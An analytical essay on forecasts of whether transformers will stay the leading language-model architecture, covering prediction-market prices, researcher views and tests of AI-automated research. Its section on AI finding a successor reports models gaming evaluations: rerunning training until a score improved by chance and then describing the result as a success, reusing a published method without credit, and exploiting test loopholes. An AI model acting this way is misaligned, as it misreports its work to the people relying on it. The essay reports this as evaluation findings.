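The oldest of these questions is Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which a user called Matthew_Barnett wrote about language modelling in December 2025. On the public evidence, the answer was yes. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a survey from October 2025 in which Fichtl and colleagues found only transformers among the top ten models on the major benchmarks. In May 2024 Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* put almost the same proposition as the Frankle–Rush wager. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, wrote Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures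 still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance that transformers still lead | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, for December 2025 | October 2024 | 85% | 61 |
| Metaculus, for December 2025 | Near closing | 94% | 66 |
| Metaculus, for January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus, for January 2027 | November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold, Gao's question for January 2026 | December 2024 | 68% | 55 |
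| Manifold, Gao's question for January 2026 | December 2025 | 97% | 70 |
| Manifold, Frankle–Rush wager | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold, Frankle–Rush wager | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

These numbers are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the chance of losing the lead is the same every year, a 72% chance of keeping it for two and a quarter years means a risk of about 14% a year. The other Metaculus question stood at 85% in the same month with fourteen months to run, or about 13% a year. The two forecasts therefore imply nearly the same yearly risk, although 85% looks much higher than 72%.

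The estimated chance of surviving to a fixed date rises as the date approaches, even if forecasters learn nothing new. At a constant yearly risk of 14%, the transformer's estimated chance of surviving to January 2027 would have risen from 72% to about 85% by November 2025. It rose to 98%, which implies a risk of about 2% a year, so forecasters had also become more confident in the transformer itself.

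If the transformer has a 14% chance of being replaced each year, it has less than a one-in-four chance of lasting another ten years, compared with about four in five if the yearly chance is 2%. The forecast that AI will stay much as it is concerns periods of this length. The implied chance of survival moved from one of these figures to the other in thirteen months, based on the judgement of fewer than twenty people.

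### Why Manifold stood so much lower

The same arithmetic makes the Manifold prices for the wager look odd. The price of 56% in August 2025 implies a risk of about a third per year that the transformer will lose its lead. By April 2026 the price had risen to 64%, but because less time was left, the implied annual risk had grown to almost a half. It is hard to believe that many traders thought the risk was that high.

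Thin trading explains part of this. In the eight months between those two prices, only three more people traded, and the total volume rose from about 23,000 units of play money to about 25,000. Someone who believed the Metaculus figure of 98% could have bought at 64% and expected a profit of about 53% by January, but play money gives people little reason to look for such trades. Manifold's traders may also overestimate the chance of upsets like this. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* gave a 25% chance that a company would train an enormous state-space model within four months, but no company announced one.

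Gao's question gives a rough idea of how much thin trading matters, because its rules are clear. A design counts as a replacement only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and close calls go to the transformer. Even so, the question stood at 68% in December 2024, 17 points below the Metaculus figure from two months earlier for nearly the same date. The gap on the wager was 34 points, and its unclear rules are the most likely reason for the other 17 points.

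The wager doesn't define "Transformer-like". One trader asked whether mixture-of-experts models count, and another reported Rush's answer that they do if the experts are transformers. A question about Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, got no such answer.

Other Manifold questions settle the point in different ways. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which stood at 16% with five traders, does not count hybrids as a loss. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, at 51%, depends on whether attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Kimi K3 easily passes that test. A hybrid with three Mamba layers for every attention layer would fail it, although a Mamba-2 layer and a linear-attention layer do nearly the same calculation, so the question could resolve against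 the transformer because of what engineers called a layer.

Manifold traders also bet on whether a significantly different design would match ordinary language models at most tasks by the end of 2026. The market probability was 27% in the spring. One trader put the chance at 75%, arguing that Mamba-3, released in March, seemed to meet the conditions already. This trader had the same facts as the rest of the market but interpreted the question differently.

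One trader on the wager sold a bet against the transformer for a reason related to the technology. The trader had concluded that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work instead on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. If so, the transformer would survive partly because few researchers were trying to replace it.

### What researchers expect

Prominent researchers have been less willing to give numbers. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". According to *The Post-Transformer Era*, he has also complained that scaling led everyone to do the same thing. He is describing where the next gains will come from, without giving a date, and he would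 be right whether researchers found a new network design, a better training objective or a cleverer way to use the transformer.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI) with some innovation, and puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. But nobody could check this forecast without knowing what counts as a big idea. A memory that lasts between conversations might qualify, and developers could add one to a transformer.

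OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the most specific prediction about design. Dubach reports that he told students to expect a new architecture that improves on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. If Gundlach and colleagues' projection is right, that gain would be equivalent to having hundreds of times as much compute. Altman gave no date, so the prediction can't be shown to be wrong.

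Dubach thinks Altman is probably right, because some of the transformer's weaknesses are mathematical. Duman Keles and colleagues proved that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a good reason to replace some attention layers, as the designers of hybrids have done. But it doesn't show that a layer requiring less computation can do the same job, and most hybrids keep some full attention, which suggests that no such layer can do so yet.

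The broadest evidence is a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question did not specify an architecture, so the result is not a direct forecast about the transformer, though people often cite it as one. A respondent who expected transformers with better memory and more reinforcement learning to reach AGI could have given the same answer. The question was also about AGI, and AI could keep gaining capability for a long time without reaching it. Most respondents were academics, who cannot afford to run large models, and they answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

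A company's spending may reveal more than its leaders' statements. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told its staff on 17 June 2026 that Shazeer was joining from Google. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and part of his team back from his start-up. Shazeer helped invent the transformer and was an early advocate of mixture of experts. He will lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to a post by its research chief described in 虎嗅's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026).

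龙玥, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI*, cites press reports that Shazeer will both look for new architectures and keep improving the transformer. His job is therefore broader than it seemed to those who took the move as a sign that even the transformer's inventors are giving up on it. The hire also makes sense even if OpenAI doesn't expect a successor to the transformer. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, as Anthropic now does, a design that is 10% more efficient saves $4 billion a year.

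### Few precedents and a narrow question

Forecasters have very little history to go on. Over the past 25 years, the leading design for language models changed about twice, from counting short runs of words to recurrent networks, and then to transformers. If replacements come at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 55%. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the usual 95% interval for it gives a ten-year chance between 9% and 94%.

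The old rate may also no longer apply. Far more people now work on AI, with far more computing power, which should speed up the search for a replacement. But the transformer has had nine years of tuning and has chips built to suit it, which could make it harder to replace.

The benchmarks also bias these forecasts toward the transformer. The wager and both Metaculus questions concern language tasks, where transformers are strongest, so a robot controller of LeCun's kind could change all of robotics without affecting any of them. A new design can't lead a benchmark until someone pays for a very large training run. One trader on Gao's question bet on the transformer because they doubted that companies would risk so much on something new. The design that wins in 2032 may already exist as a small model in a paper, and a 98% forecast that a transformer will lead in January 2027 would still be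 correct.

The biggest problem here is that all these questions are about network design, not the training objective or how people use a model. Frankle would win if a text diffusion model built from transformer layers took the lead, and Rush would win if a pure Mamba model did, even though only the Mamba model would predict the next token. The near-certainty on Metaculus is therefore not evidence that AI will remain predictive.

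### Whether AI could find the successor

Forecasts based on the past assume that people do the searching for new architectures. But in the roundup *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher known as Davidad guessed that by December 2026 AI would probably have closed the loop of improving its own algorithms. That month has come, and the evidence on whether this has happened is mixed.

Epoch AI ran the most direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new way to train a model after pretraining. The models had no internet access and started from a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

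Neither model came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have got even that by reusing older methods. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote up their results as successes. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

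Newer models, whose training data probably included SDPO, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as coming up with one.

A search for new architectures would not need a bigger budget than this. If the GPUs were H100s running at half their peak speed, 3,000 hours would give about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough for about 50 training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP each. A capable AI researcher could use those runs to check whether a new design's loss falls faster with scale than a transformer's, the test Kaiser proposed.

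AI already does well when a program can score each attempt quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image classifier in the shortest time. Fable cut the record by 7.6% with a technique of its own, though it also exploited loopholes in the test. The earlier models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly shortened the training schedule. In a similar task from Prime Intellect, agents try to reduce the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter GPT needs to reach a fixed loss. The starting recipe takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. The successful changes improve the optimiser, so the network would remain a transformer however few training steps it needed.

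AI has done less well on harder tests of invention. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026) reports discouraging results on MLS-Bench, whose 140 tasks require a better machine-learning method instead of a higher score. Anthropic describes a similar limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Replacing the transformer would be a major paradigm shift. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that companies pay extraordinary sums for the few people who can direct research, even while they automate more of it.

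None of this is a reliable guide to 2028. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test, and the length of tasks models can complete is growing about tenfold a year. In mathematics, AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in about two years. A proof checker helped, and machine learning has a partial equivalent in the loss, which anyone can measure. But determining whether an unfamiliar design will be better at a million times the scale is much harder than checking a proof. Automated research could even strengthen the transformer's position for a while, because agents that try thousands of small changes will mostly improve the design they start from.

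### Two questions that would settle it

A useful forecast would ask about the training objective and the network design separately, with the awkward cases decided in advance. For the objective, the question could be:

> On 1 January 2032, will any of the three highest-scoring systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index get less than 14 points of its score from training to predict existing text, images, sound or video?

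A yes would refute the claim that AI stays predictive. A system that would fall only fourteen points behind without training to predict existing text does not mainly depend on that training, since fourteen points is about one year of progress at the recent rate. A system that skipped this training would also count, and its developers would surely announce it. For other systems, a developer could estimate the gap by training smaller versions with and without the predictive stage. Filling in masked words and imitating text that another model wrote both count as predicting existing text. Predicting a network's own summaries of a video does not, so a system trained only the way JEPA is would give a yes, as would a general version of AlphaZero.

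For the network design:

> On 1 January 2032, will the highest-scoring open-weight model on the same index use full or sparse attention in at least 10% of its layers?

Here a yes would mean that the transformer had survived. The question is limited to open-weight models because anyone can inspect their layers, while the leading companies keep their own models' layers secret. Sparse attention includes designs such as DeepSeek-V4's, which also compress earlier text. Layers with a fixed-size memory don't count, whatever their makers call them. Kimi K3 would pass with 26%, and so would a text diffusion model built from ordinary transformer layers. A pure Mamba model would fail, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.
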